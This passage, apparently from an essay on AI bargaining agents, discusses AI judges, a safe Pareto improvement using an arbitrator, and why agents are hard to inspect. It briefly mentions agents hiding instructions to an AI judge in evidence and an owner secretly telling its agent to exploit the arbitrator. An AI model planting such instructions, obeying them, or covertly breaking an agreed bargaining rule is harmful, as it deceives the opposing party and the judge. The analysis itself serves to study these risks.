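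An AI judge could keep up with the agents and apply a standard such as "excessive" or "reasonable efforts", but it is uncertain whether it would do so well. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave an older model, GPT-4o, a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier tried on American federal judges. The model followed precedent and was unaffected by whether the defendant was sympathetic, while the human judges were swayed by sympathy and not by precedent. The model's consistency would be useful in a dispute about what a contract means, but less so when a party seeks relief for hardship, because the judge must then respond to that party's circumstances. The parties' agents might also learn which arguments sway a particular model, or hide instructions to it in their evidence. A right of appeal to a person would help in cases that are worth the cost.

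### Making a clash less costly

Making a clash less harmful can leave both sides worse off. Suppose the owners of the two bargaining agents agree that if both agents demand 70, an arbitrator will take a fee of 20 and divide the other 80 equally. A clash now gives each side 40 instead of nothing. Because 40 is also more than the 30 an agent gets by waiting while the other commits, both agents will always demand 70. Each side will then get 40, less than the average of 42 it got before.

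In 2021, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way around this, which they called a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one side better off and nobody worse off. Theirs is safe because it doesn't depend on predicting what the agents will do. In this example, the owners would agree to the arbitrator but instruct their agents to bargain exactly as if a clash still paid nothing. The agents then clash no more often than before, and each clash costs less.

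| | Each side's share after a clash | How often they clash | Average for each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arbitrator | 0 | 16% | 42 |
| Arbitrator, and the agents take account of it | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| Arbitrator, and the agents ignore it | 40 | 16% | 48.4 |

The owners don't have to agree on who deserves the 70 or how often their agents would have clashed. If the agents behave as they would without the arbitrator, adding the arbitrator leaves both sides 40 better off in every clash and changes no other outcome.

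It is hard to ensure that the agents ignore the arbitrator. An owner could secretly tell its agent about the arbitrator's 40, and that agent would then always demand 70. Against an opponent that still commits 40% of the time, it would average 58 (60% of 70, plus 40% of 40), while the honest side would average 34. Each owner therefore needs to inspect the other's agent, as Tennenholtz's programs inspect each other. Inspection is simple for two lines of code but much harder for a language model, because nobody can yet reliably predict a model's behaviour by reading its program.
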